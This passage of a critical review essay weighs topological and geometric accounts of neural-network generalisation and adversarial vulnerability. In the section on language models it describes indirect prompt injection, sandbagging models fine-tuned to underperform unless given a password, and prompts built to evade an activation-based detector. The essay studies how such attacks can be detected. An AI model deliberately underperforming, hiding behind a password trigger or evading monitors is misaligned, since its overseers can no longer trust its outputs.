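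The correlation is clear, but it is partly built into the method, because the measured dimension also depends on how far the region is from the search's starting point. If a network is easy to fool, the search ends near its starting point, so the samples are still almost pure noise and their participation ratio is close to 3,072. The region's ordinary dimension is 3,072 in every network. The network's confidence changes continuously, so any input with confidence above 90% is surrounded by a small ball of inputs that are also above 90%.

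Salvatore and colleagues also model the region as an ellipsoid in a random position. As its dimension rises, its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50, a distance of about 7. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value has a length of only 1.7, so filling the space doesn't by itself bring a region within reach of such a change. One network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, depending on the class, so a network can become much more robust while its regions remain very large.

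They argue that the features account doesn't explain why the entire region shrinks in robust networks. But a network that stops using thousands of weak features also stops responding to thousands of directions, so both accounts predict some shrinkage. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to networks representing more features than they have neurons.

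Adversarial training is a likely confounder, since it could both make a network robust and shrink its class regions. None of the networks was trained specifically to reduce the participation ratio. A more direct test would penalise a high ratio during training, without adversarial examples, and check whether robust accuracy rises.

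## Do adversarial inputs have a topological signature, and does it explain them?

Accounts based on high-dimensional geometry describe the space of inputs. Other researchers have used persistent homology to compare the network's internal responses to altered and ordinary inputs.

### A graph for each input

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, turn a network's response to one image into a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the edge from neuron u to neuron v in the next layer has strength

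|activation of u × weight from u to v|

If u has an activation of 2 and the weight is −0.5, the strength is 1. Adding the edges from strongest to weakest produces the barcode, as in neural persistence. Loops were of little use because edges join only neighbouring layers, so there are no triangles to fill a loop and almost every loop lasts to the end.

One study tested a small convolutional network that classified 98.7% of MNIST digits correctly. It altered 50 images in nine ways each, once for every wrong digit, to make 450 adversarial examples. To save computation, it used only the strongest 1% of edges in each layer, then kept the pieces with bars longer than a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, these pieces contained many more edges for adversarial examples than for ordinary images. A detector that counted the edges correctly classified 96.9% of 450 adversarial and 450 ordinary images.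 Its accuracy was 98.4% when the adversarial examples fooled the network with high confidence.

The detector depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.05 it missed 158 of the 450 adversarial examples, and above 0.1 the ordinary images had no edges left to count. The barcode also doesn't seem to determine the network's answer. In one example, a 1 altered so that the network classified it as a 7 had a barcode similar to that of the original 1. The barcode of a 7 that the network classified as a 1 was less similar to the original's, even though both images got the same answer.

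### Edges that training neglected

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, use the same edge strengths but choose the edges independently of the input. They keep the edges whose weights grew least in magnitude during training, which were the lowest 2.5% in a small MNIST network and the lowest 30% in selected layers of a CIFAR-10 ResNet. They call these edges under-optimised and hypothesise that information from ordinary images travels along a few well-trained "highway" edges, while adversarial examples also exploit the under-optimised ones.

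The name may be misleading. A weight that shrinks from 0.05 to zero has a growth of −0.05, so this rule selects it before a weight that stays at 0.03. If training shrinks more than 2.5% of the weights in the MNIST network, as seems likely, the rule selects the edges whose weights shrank most, not those whose weights stayed the same.

Goibert and colleagues trained a detector only on the barcodes of ordinary images. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it rates a random ordinary image as more normal than a random adversarial one. For a ResNet trained on SVHN, the detector scored 0.87 under one standard attack, compared with 0.78 and 0.71 for two earlier methods. On CIFAR-10 the results were about equal, and on CIFAR-100 the detector could barely detect two subtler kinds of attack.

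Under-optimised edges gave better detection of adversarial inputs than well-optimised ones in the CIFAR-10 ResNet, which supports part of the hypothesis. Barcodes also did better overall than a simpler detector that used the strengths of the same edges directly, so the topology seems to help with detection.

Both studies compared adversarial examples with unaltered images, so they don't show whether harmless noise would leave the same signature. In the previous section's linear classifier with 3,071 unused coordinates, edges from those coordinates have strength zero for ordinary inputs. The adversarial change raises all of these strengths to the same small value. Randomly increasing or decreasing each coordinate by the same amount produces an identical graph, because the graph ignores signs, but the resulting input isn't adversarial.

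In a deeper network, the two kinds of change could still produce different activations in later layers. But handwritten digits have large areas of plain background, so a detector might partly respond to any change there. Testing the detectors on images with random noise of the same size would show whether it does.

### Activations in language models

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) studied six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters: Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Phi-3-medium and Llama 3 70B. Its inputs differ from the usual adversarial examples because the changes need not be small or hard to notice.

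One kind of attack was indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides a second instruction in text that the model retrieves for the user. The other was sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer certain questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password, and treated the "locked" state, without the password, as adversarial.

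Each point in their analysis is a prompt, represented by the activations at its last token. At layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32, they drew 64 groups of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 groups of 4,096 poisoned ones, and computed a barcode for each group. They summarised each barcode with 41 numbers:

- The mean, minimum, maximum, median, two quartiles and standard deviation of five quantities. These are the distance at which pieces merge, the distances at which loops appear and disappear, the ratio of those two distances, and how long loops last.
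- The number of bars, their total length and their entropy, separately for pieces and loops. Entropy is higher when the bars have more equal lengths.

They then removed statistics that were strongly correlated with others, leaving four to nine per layer for Mistral. A logistic regression on the remaining statistics classified every test group correctly at every tested layer of all six models. It also separated the locked and unlocked states perfectly.

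In poisoned groups, pieces merged at larger distances, so the activations were more dispersed. These groups usually had fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", although the points are further apart. The table shows how many more loops the clean groups had on average in three of the models.

| Layer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3-mini |
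|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 80 | 119 | 59 |
| 16 | 18 | 155 | 49 |
| 24 | 80 | 154 | 117 |
| 32 | 192 | 166 | −136 |

Some of these differences could come from size alone. If every distance in a group doubled, pieces would merge and loops would appear at twice the distance, and the loops would last twice as long. The number of loops would stay the same, so a fall in that number is better evidence of a change in shape. But this fall was the least consistent of the three main findings. The number of loops rose instead in the last tested layer of Phi-3-mini and changed in no consistent direction in Llama 3 70B.

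The sandbagging results don't fully support the claim of a signature common to both attacks. Llama 3 8B mostly followed the expected pattern, but in Mistral, loops appeared earlier in the locked state than in the unlocked state from layer 16 onwards.

The perfect classification is also less impressive because the classifier judges groups of prompts rather than single prompts. Using a measurement that differs between clean and poisoned prompts by a tenth of a standard deviation would classify a single prompt correctly only 52% of the time, but using its average over 4,096 prompts would classify a group correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Training and test groups must also share many prompts, because the data set has about 62,000 examples and 64 separate groups of 4,096 would require over 262,000. Group size doesn't fully explain the result, though, since groups of 100 were enough for perfect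 classification in Mistral's later layers.

Fay and colleagues also tested prompts from a public contest, including some that contestants had designed to evade an activation-based detector. The clean prompts had 12 loops and the attacks had 4. But the clean barcode also had more bars for connected components, 64 compared with 50 for the attacks. Each distinct point starts one such bar, so the attack group probably had fewer distinct points, which could by itself reduce the number of loops.

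Fay and colleagues also ran an analysis that does work on single prompts. It treats each position in the model's list of activations as a point whose coordinates are its values in two consecutive layers. In Mistral, the total length of the loops was greater for clean prompts until around layer 12, then greater for poisoned prompts. In Phi-3-mini, it was greater for clean prompts throughout. Shuffling the positions removed the difference in Mistral, so the difference depends on how particular activations change from one layer to the next.

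### What do linear probes leave out?

Fay and colleagues concede that linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's activations, also separate clean from poisoned prompts accurately. In Mistral, the best of three probes labelled 99.5% of single prompts correctly at layer 1 and all of them at the other four layers tested. They say that barcodes generally outperform the probes, but they compare barcodes computed from groups of thousands of prompts with probes that classify single prompts. A practical detector has to judge one prompt at a time, which the probes already do very well.

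Fay and colleagues argue that probes don't explain how the two classes differ geometrically, and that barcodes show the structural basis of the separation. The first claim is partly right. A probe finds one geometric difference, a direction that separates the two classes, but it doesn't describe how the points are arranged within each class.

The second claim is wrong, because a barcode contains no information about where a cloud of points lies. If you copy a cloud and move the copy far to one side, a probe can separate the two perfectly although their barcodes are identical. If you keep the copy's centre in place and double the distances between its points, the barcodes differ but no straight boundary separates the clouds well. The barcodes therefore describe a separate difference between clean and poisoned activations and can't explain why the probes work.

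Simpler measures also detect some of this second difference. Fay and colleagues subtracted a baseline from each prompt's activations and found that, in deeper layers, the average angle between the results was usually larger for poisoned prompts. Persistent homology adds information about loops, but Fay and colleagues don't try to interpret the loops.

The greater spread might also have little to do with attacks. The hidden instructions came from several collections of safety and security tests, and their variety alone could spread out the activations. Adding equally varied but harmless instructions to the clean prompts would help test this.

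### A signature is not a source of vulnerability

The signatures in these studies appear after someone has altered the input, so they are effects of the alteration. A detector that uses them can be very accurate without showing why the network was vulnerable in the first place.

A signature inside the network could still be part of how the network reaches the wrong answer. To test this, researchers could block the under-optimised edges while the network processes an adversarial example, without retraining it, and see whether the correct answer returns. They could also look for adversarial examples that leave no signature, which would show that the network can make the error without it. Gebhart and Schrater doubt that an attacker who knew their method could do much to evade it, but they didn't test this.

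Two results suggest that the signatures aren't closely related to vulnerability. Fay and colleagues measured how evenly neighbouring activations spread in different directions for poisoned prompts whose hidden instructions the model executed, refused or ignored. In the middle layers, the spread was more even than for clean prompts when the model executed the instructions, but also when it ignored them and the attack failed. Goibert and colleagues found that their detector worked almost as well on adversarially trained networks as on ordinary ones. Adversarial training makes successful attacks rarer, but those that succeed apparently leave much the same signature.

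To show that a topological property explains vulnerability, researchers would need to measure it before any attack and find that it predicts which networks or inputs are easy to fool. They would also need to change the property while keeping accuracy and other likely influences the same, and find that vulnerability changes as a result.

The under-optimised edges are a reasonable candidate because they can be identified before an attack. But Goibert and colleagues define them as a fixed share of each selected layer, so two networks of the same design have the same number of these edges, even if one is robust and the other is vulnerable. A fixed cut-off for weight growth would let the number vary between networks, but it would still fail the rescaling test, because rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights changes how much they have grown.

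### Pruning, regularisation and certification

Goibert and colleagues came closest to such an intervention when they pruned edges from an MNIST network. In a ReLU network, each active path from an input value to an output contributes the product of its weights, and the output's sensitivity to that input value is the sum of these contributions. From this, they suggest that fewer active paths should mean lower sensitivity. But contributions can cancel, so removing a path can also raise sensitivity. If two paths contribute 3 and −2.9, the sensitivity is 0.1, and removing the second path raises it to 3.

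In the paper's trial, removing about 67% of the edges seemed to improve accuracy under attack, but this is far more than the 2.5% used for detection in the same kind of network. The trial also used a pruning method that retrains the remaining weights, so the improvement may not be due to the removed edges. The paper describes earlier evidence on pruning and robustness as unclear. Removing the same number of well-optimised edges would be a helpful comparison.

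Topological regularisation would be another way to intervene. It adds a term to the training loss that rewards a chosen kind of barcode, such as one with more small loops. If the network became harder to fool, researchers would still have to rule out simpler causes, such as smaller distances between activations. Fay and colleagues leave the use of topology in training to future work. *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) instead alters the topology of the inputs, which are point clouds. It also optimises directly for misclassification, so its success doesn't show that the topological change caused the errors.

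Certification provides the clearest case of a property that researchers can measure before an attack. Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations*, designed a classifier that takes barcodes as its input. They limited how fast its outputs can change, so that moving the ends of the bars by at most ε changes each class's score by at most Kε. If the correct class leads by a margin M, an attack has to lower its score and raise another's by a total of M. The answer is therefore safe whenever

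ε < M/(2K)

With K = 1 and a margin of 0.4, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the answer. Because barcodes are stable, the guarantee can extend to small movements of the original points.

They compared this classifier with PersLay, a standard network for barcodes, on a benchmark of point clouds. Both models used only the bars for loops. The table shows their accuracy when an attacker can change the barcode by up to ε.

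| Classifier | No attack | ε = 0.00001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersLay | 84.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Certified classifier | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 74.6% | 51.3% |

The comparison gives PersLay an advantage, because its figures count every input on which one particular attack failed, while those for the certified classifier count only guaranteed successes. PersLay still did much worse under attack. Agerberg and colleagues suggest this may be partly because adding very short bars to a barcode hardly changes it by the usual measure of distance.

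Since both classifiers used topological information, that information alone can't explain the difference in robustness. The guarantee comes from the margin and the limit K, which are geometric properties of the classifier. A pixel-based classifier with the same kind of limit would have a similar guarantee without using any topology.

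## Can an invariant explain a network's behaviour without a mechanism?

Agerberg and colleagues give a guarantee for their classifier that holds even if nobody knows how it reaches its answers. Rabiza argues that large neural networks need more explanations that leave out the inner workings.

Rabiza argues that one neuron's contribution to an answer depends on what many other neurons are doing, so a large network has too many combinations to check. Success in taking a small network apart therefore doesn't show that anyone could do the same with a large one. But a property of the whole network stays easy to state however many parts the network has. Rabiza thinks that citing such a property can explain the network's behaviour if the network would have behaved differently had the property been different.

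A system's global properties don't explain its behaviour just because its parts are hard to follow. For example, a stock market has too many interacting trades to follow individually, but the number of listed companies doesn't explain a crash. Researchers have to show that the outcome depends on the property, and Rabiza finds that few have done so in published studies.

Some of the best evidence he cites concerns graph neural networks, which take a graph as input. Such a network might predict that a player will take up basketball because many of the player's friends enjoy ball games. A tool called CF-GNNExplainer searches for the smallest set of edges whose deletion from the input graph changes a prediction, then runs the model again to confirm the change. This is an intervention, but it changes the input rather than the network, so it explains one prediction and not why the network generalises.

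Other cases are weaker. In one study, researchers grouped a text classifier's predictions into clusters and found that posts about atheism and religion overlapped and had high error rates. Nobody tested whether moving the clusters would remove the errors. Rabiza calls such cases "candidate explanations" and adds that changing one topological property usually changes several related ones. This is a reason to excuse the lack of experiments, but it also makes it harder to know whether the cited property explains the behaviour.

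### Ten thousand random architectures

One of Rabiza's candidates comes from Stier and Granitzer's *Structural Analysis of Sparse Neural Networks* (2019). They generated 10,000 random graphs with 50 to 500 vertices and turned each into a network for classifying handwritten digits. About half came from the Watts–Strogatz model, which produces small-world graphs, and half from the Barabási–Albert model, which produces scale-free ones. They gave every edge a direction so that the graph had no cycles. The image feeds into the vertices with no incoming edges (the sources), and the vertices with no outgoing edges (the sinks) feed into the ten outputs.

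The eccentricity of a vertex is the number of steps from it to the farthest vertex. Eccentricity tended to vary more from vertex to vertex in the more accurate networks. Rabiza's candidate explanation is that a network was accurate because its eccentricity had a high variance, and would have been less accurate with a lower variance.

Stier and Granitzer also tried to predict accuracy from 25 properties of the graphs. The table compares the results of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, with those of a linear regression.

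| Properties used | R², random forest | R², linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 0.971 | 0.863 |
| Only the numbers of vertices, edges, sources and sinks | 0.966 | 0.652 |
| The other 21 | 0.931 | 0.848 |

With all 25 properties available, the random forest relied almost entirely on the number of sinks, which had an importance of 0.912 out of a total of 1. The variance of eccentricity had an importance of 0.002, which rose to 0.30 only when Stier and Granitzer withheld the four counts. Rabiza doesn't mention this. Stier and Granitzer also conclude that the numbers of vertices and edges were most important, although their importances were about 0.001 each.

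Sinks plausibly matter because having too few creates a bottleneck. If a graph has only one sink, the network has to reduce everything it has computed about an image to a single number before choosing among ten digits. The bottleneck would probably lower accuracy a lot when there are very few sinks and only a little once there are enough. That would fit the accuracies, which clustered around 20%, 35% and 95%, with few between 40% and 85%. It would also explain why a linear regression on the four counts did much worse than a random forest.

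The type of graph also affects the number of sinks. In the Barabási–Albert model, each new vertex attaches to earlier ones. If the edges point to the earlier vertices, as Stier and Granitzer describe, only the few starting vertices can be sinks. These graphs did worse than the others, and 2,618 of the 5,018 reached an accuracy above 30%. Stier and Granitzer report that leaving them out didn't change how well the graph properties predicted accuracy.

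None of this counts against topological explanation in general. The number of sinks doesn't depend on how the graph is drawn, so it is a topological property in Kostić's loose sense and a better candidate for an explanation than eccentricity. But its importance in a random forest shows only a correlation. A direct test would add sinks to a graph while keeping the other counts and the variance of eccentricity as constant as possible.

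Later studies of sparse networks handled size more carefully. *Correlation Analysis between the Robustness of Sparse Neural Networks and their Random* (2021) used random graphs with a nearly even spread of parameter counts. The sample therefore includes networks of every size, but other properties can still increase with size, so a fair test has to compare networks of the same size.

*Deconstructing the Structure of Sparse Neural Networks* (2020) comes closer to isolating the effect of structure. It took the connection patterns that four algorithms had found for a ResNet-18, gave them new random weights, and retrained them on CIFAR-10. At each level of sparsity, patterns from lottery-ticket pruning did about as well as random ones. Patterns from two other methods, DNW and RigL, did better than random, especially when few connections remained. So some feature of the pattern besides the number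 of connections seems to matter, perhaps just how many connections each layer keeps.

### Does the appeal to signals bring causes back in?

Rabiza supports his claim about eccentricity by arguing that a high variance implies a mixture of short and long routes through the network. Short routes help signals and gradients travel during training, as skip connections do in a ResNet, while long routes allow more steps of processing. Lowering the variance would damage one or the other and so probably reduce accuracy.

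But a high variance doesn't imply mixed routes. Suppose 50 vertices, numbered 0 to 49, stand in a line, with an edge from each to the next lower number. A signal's only route from 49 to 0 has 49 steps. Eccentricity ignores the direction of edges, so it ranges from 25 in the middle to 49 at the ends, with a variance of 52. Adding an edge from 49 straight to 0 creates a skip connection, so the signal can also take a one-step route. But the new edge turns the graph into a ring, where every vertex has an eccentricity of 25 and the variance is zero. High variance and mixed routes may still go together in the graphs that Stier and Granitzer generated, but someone would have to check.

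Where they do go together, much of Rabiza's argument is causal. Gradients travel through the network in a process, and the claim that short routes help them is a claim about what would happen if someone changed the routes. By Ross's distinction, this makes the explanation both topological and causal. The part about long routes is different, because the advantage of deep networks over shallow ones is established by mathematical proof.

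Rabiza accepts mixed explanations of this kind, as long as the topology is what explains the behaviour. That seems reasonable, but an explanation that depends on how training goes needs experimental support, and a confounder such as the number of sinks can undermine it.

He also says more generally that topological properties don't come before the outcomes they explain, which is one of his reasons for calling the explanations non-causal. Here they do come first, because Stier and Granitzer chose each graph before training the network.

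### Networks as mathematical objects

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, gives a different reason for thinking that explanations of neural networks are non-causal. A trained network is a mathematical function, and it is the same function whichever computer evaluates it. The electrical events in a chip are causes, but they belong to one implementation, which may have bugs or faults that the function lacks. On this view, even a step-by-step account of a network's calculations is non-causal.

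The network's output still depends on its input, and the function it computes depends on the training data and method. Buijsman derives the direction of this dependence from the order of execution. The data must be available before training and the input before the output, so a later step can't affect an earlier one.

Some explanations do not depend on a mechanism. Buijsman's example is a theorem about fairness. Suppose a medical test detects 80% of people with a disease in each of two groups, and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. If half of one group has the disease and a fifth of the other, the test flags 45% of the first group and 24% of the second. It could flag equal shares only if its detection rate or false-positive rate differed between the groups, or if it flagged sick and healthy people at the same rate, which would make it useless. This explanation by constraint applies to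 every possible classifier, so the mechanism inside any particular one is irrelevant.

Buijsman also considers whether Woodward's four conditions for an intervention still make sense if "depends on" replaces "is caused by":

- The intervention changes the property.
- While it does so, nothing else determines the property's value.
- It affects the outcome only through the property.
- It is unrelated to other influences on the outcome.

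He thinks changes to inputs and training data can meet these conditions. The third is harder to meet with changes to an invariant. Adding the skip connection described above changed the variance of eccentricity, but also the number of edges and the shortest route from source to sink. Such confounding is equally a problem whether or not the dependence counts as causal.

For some of the most important proposals, the order of execution also doesn't establish which quantity depends on the other. Once training ends, a network's flatness and its error on new data both have definite values, and neither is calculated from the other. A claim that one depends on the other therefore needs other evidence.

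Räz's *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* (2022) draws on Wesley Salmon's statistical account of explanation. In this account, a factor is relevant if knowing it changes the probability of the outcome, and a good explanation sorts cases into groups that no further relevant factor can divide. Suppose 90% of scans with a dark patch show a disease and 20% of the others do, whatever else is in the image. Sorting by the patch is then enough. Räz proves that such groupings are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics, the shortest summaries that keep all the information about the outcome.

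This connects Salmon's account to the information bottleneck, a theory on which a network learns to compress its input while keeping the information that predicts the label. Buijsman describes a version in which training has two phases. The network first stores increasing information about its inputs, then discards what doesn't help predict the label, and without the second phase it would overfit much more. That counterfactual needs better support. In exact arithmetic, a one-to-one layer discards nothing, so the amount of compression researchers measure can depend on how coarsely they round the activations.

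Statistical relevance is still useful for filtering out properties that add little to a prediction. For the random architectures, adding 21 properties to the four counts raised R² only from 0.966 to 0.971, so once the counts are known, the variance of eccentricity can hardly improve the prediction. But we can't tell from probabilities alone which of two related quantities depends on the other.

Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that any existing account succeeds. He thinks causal explanations fail because the neurons in a deep network are too entangled for anyone to change just one. This seems wrong, because a researcher can set one neuron's activation to zero while the network runs and leave all the weights alone. Later neurons then respond only because of that change, as an intervention requires. It is still hard to find an intelligible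 pattern in the results of many such changes.

His doubt about mathematical explanations is more serious. Euler's graph clearly represents Königsberg, so we can apply a theorem about the graph to the city. But a classifier's success with strawberries and bananas also depends on how real strawberries differ from bananas, and a theorem about its internal arithmetic doesn't describe those differences. An invariant of the weights has the same limitation. Skalse and Murfet encountered it when they discussed why solutions with a low learning coefficient should work on natural data.

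### The case for mechanisms

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also want to understand whole networks, but recommend the opposite approach to Rabiza's. They argue that many existing methods explain fragments of a network's behaviour without showing how it works as a whole, so researchers should look for its functional organisation using strategies from the life sciences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require mechanistic explanations to be causal and falsifiable and to describe what really happens inside the model. A Betti number or a learning coefficient doesn't give a sequence of steps from input to output, so by this definition it isn't a mechanistic explanation, though it could still be another kind of explanation.

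Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that several plausible mechanistic explanations may fit the same behaviour, and that researchers often propose them only after seeing it. Explanations based on invariants have these problems at least as much. With 25 graph properties to choose from, a researcher can easily find one that correlates with accuracy and then think of a reason why.

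### One event, two kinds of explanation

The two approaches are easiest to compare on grokking, or delayed generalisation, which both describe. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small transformer that had learned to add two numbers a and b modulo 113. It had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it worked roughly as follows:

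- It places each number on a circle, at the angle 2πk/113 times the number, and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle.
- It combines these values using rules such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which gives the angle for a + b.
- It scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct.

The frequency k sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. A single frequency hardly separates some wrong answers from the correct one. With k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer too large by 8 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, an answer off by 8 scores about 1.4, and an answer off by 1 scores about −2.0.

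To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, which ruined the network's performance. Removing the others instead improved its loss on new pairs. They also found that the circuit grew gradually while the network was still bad at new pairs. Accuracy on those pairs jumped later, as the network lost its remaining memorised answers.

This explains how the trained network adds, which no invariant does. The learning coefficient λ is a single number that many different algorithms could share. A loop in the network's representation of numbers suggests that they lie on a circle, but a network could put numbers on a circle and still add them by looking up memorised sums. Rabiza's claim that topological explanations help to reveal a system's algorithm therefore seems too strong.

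The circuit doesn't explain why training moved to it, since the memorising solution also fitted the training pairs. The learning coefficient, λ, offers an answer. When two solutions have the same training loss, their free energies differ, leaving aside smaller terms, by the difference in λ times log n, where n is the number of training pairs. With about 3,830 pairs, log n is 8.25. If λ were lower by 10 for the general solution, a Bayesian learner would consider it about 10³⁶ times as probable as the memorising one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* develops this kind of explanation.

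The mechanism suggests a rival explanation based on weight size. One circuit that handles every pair may need smaller weights than storing thousands of answers separately, and the network was trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. To distinguish the two explanations, one could look for solutions with equally large weights but different λ and see which of them training tends to reach.

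The timing of the network's change is harder to explain. The free energy formula contains the number of examples but not the number of training steps. A Bayesian learner with 3,830 pairs would prefer the general solution from the start, so the formula doesn't explain why the network memorised first. The bounds based on the dimension of the training path don't explain the timing either, because at most they could show that the gap is small on a stretch of the path after the change.

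Nanda and colleagues did better on timing. Their measures showed the circuit growing before accuracy jumped, and they found that weaker weight decay delayed grokking. But researchers must know the circuit before they can use these measures. Estimating λ, as Hoogland and colleagues did, doesn't require knowing the circuit, but it may show only that something has changed, without showing what changed.

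The comparison partly supports Rabiza on abstraction. Networks trained from different random starts use different frequencies for modular addition. A complete description of one circuit therefore includes details that are irrelevant to why such networks generalise, and an explanation that covers all the networks has to omit those details. Nanda and colleagues' trigonometric account already omits some of them, since it works for many sets of frequencies.

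### Five roles for an invariant

Someone who says that an invariant "explains" generalisation or vulnerability could mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Role | What the claim says | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Given the property, an outcome is impossible or certain | A proof whose conditions hold for the actual network and data |
| Bound | Given the property, the outcome can't exceed some value | A proof, and an estimate of every term that is small enough to rule something out |
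| Causal difference-maker | Changing the property would change the outcome | Interventions that affect the outcome only through the property |
| Predictor | Knowing the property helps to forecast the outcome | Accurate forecasts for networks not used to fit the method, better than simple baselines give |
| Symptom | The property results from the behaviour, or from something that also produces the behaviour | Timing, or an experiment in which removing the property leaves the behaviour unchanged |

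A constraint can explain behaviour without a mechanism because it holds for every mechanism that meets its conditions. Those conditions need checking each time the constraint is applied. Knowing what would remove the constraint, such as equal rates of disease in the fairness example, helps show which facts the impossibility depends on.

A bound on the generalisation gap explains why network A has a smaller gap than network B only if A's bound is below B's actual gap. If B's gap is 12 percentage points, a bound of 10 for A guarantees that A's gap is smaller, but a bound of 50 does not. Nguyen thinks that even loose bounds help to explain why networks often generalise better with more data. They make the trend plausible, but if four times as much data lowers a bound from 200 points to 100, the theorem still allows any gap. The evidence that more data helps therefore has to come from experiments.

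To count as a difference-maker, a property should have the same effect when researchers change it in several unrelated ways. If widening the bottleneck by adding sinks improves accuracy but widening it another way doesn't, something else about the added sinks is responsible. A property can make a difference in one kind of network and not in another, so researchers should say which kind their claim covers. Those who agree with Buijsman can drop the word "causal" here, since the experiments would be the same.

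A measure can be useful for prediction without a causal explanation, just as a barometer is useful for forecasting storms. A measure that reliably identified poor networks without test data would be valuable even if nobody knew why it worked. It should still predict better than depth, learning rate or the number of parameters, because otherwise it may only be a computationally intensive way of measuring one of those.

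If an experiment fails to show that a property affects a network's behaviour, the property could still be a cause rather than a by-product. The experiment may have been too small, or may have changed something else that cancelled the effect. Knowing when a property appears during training isn't conclusive either, as with the loops in grokking networks.

The same property can be an effect in one explanation and a cause in another. Weight decay reduces the norm of the weights, so the norm is partly a result of how the network was trained, but it may also limit how complicated a function the network can compute.

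A difference-maker doesn't need a known mechanism either. Doctors had good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer long before they understood how it damages cells. Knowing the mechanism would still help researchers decide which confounders to control and predict where the effect should fail. For the random architectures, the mechanism to look for is a bottleneck at the sinks. If the bottleneck is what limits accuracy, changing the variance of eccentricity without changing the bottleneck should have little effect on accuracy.
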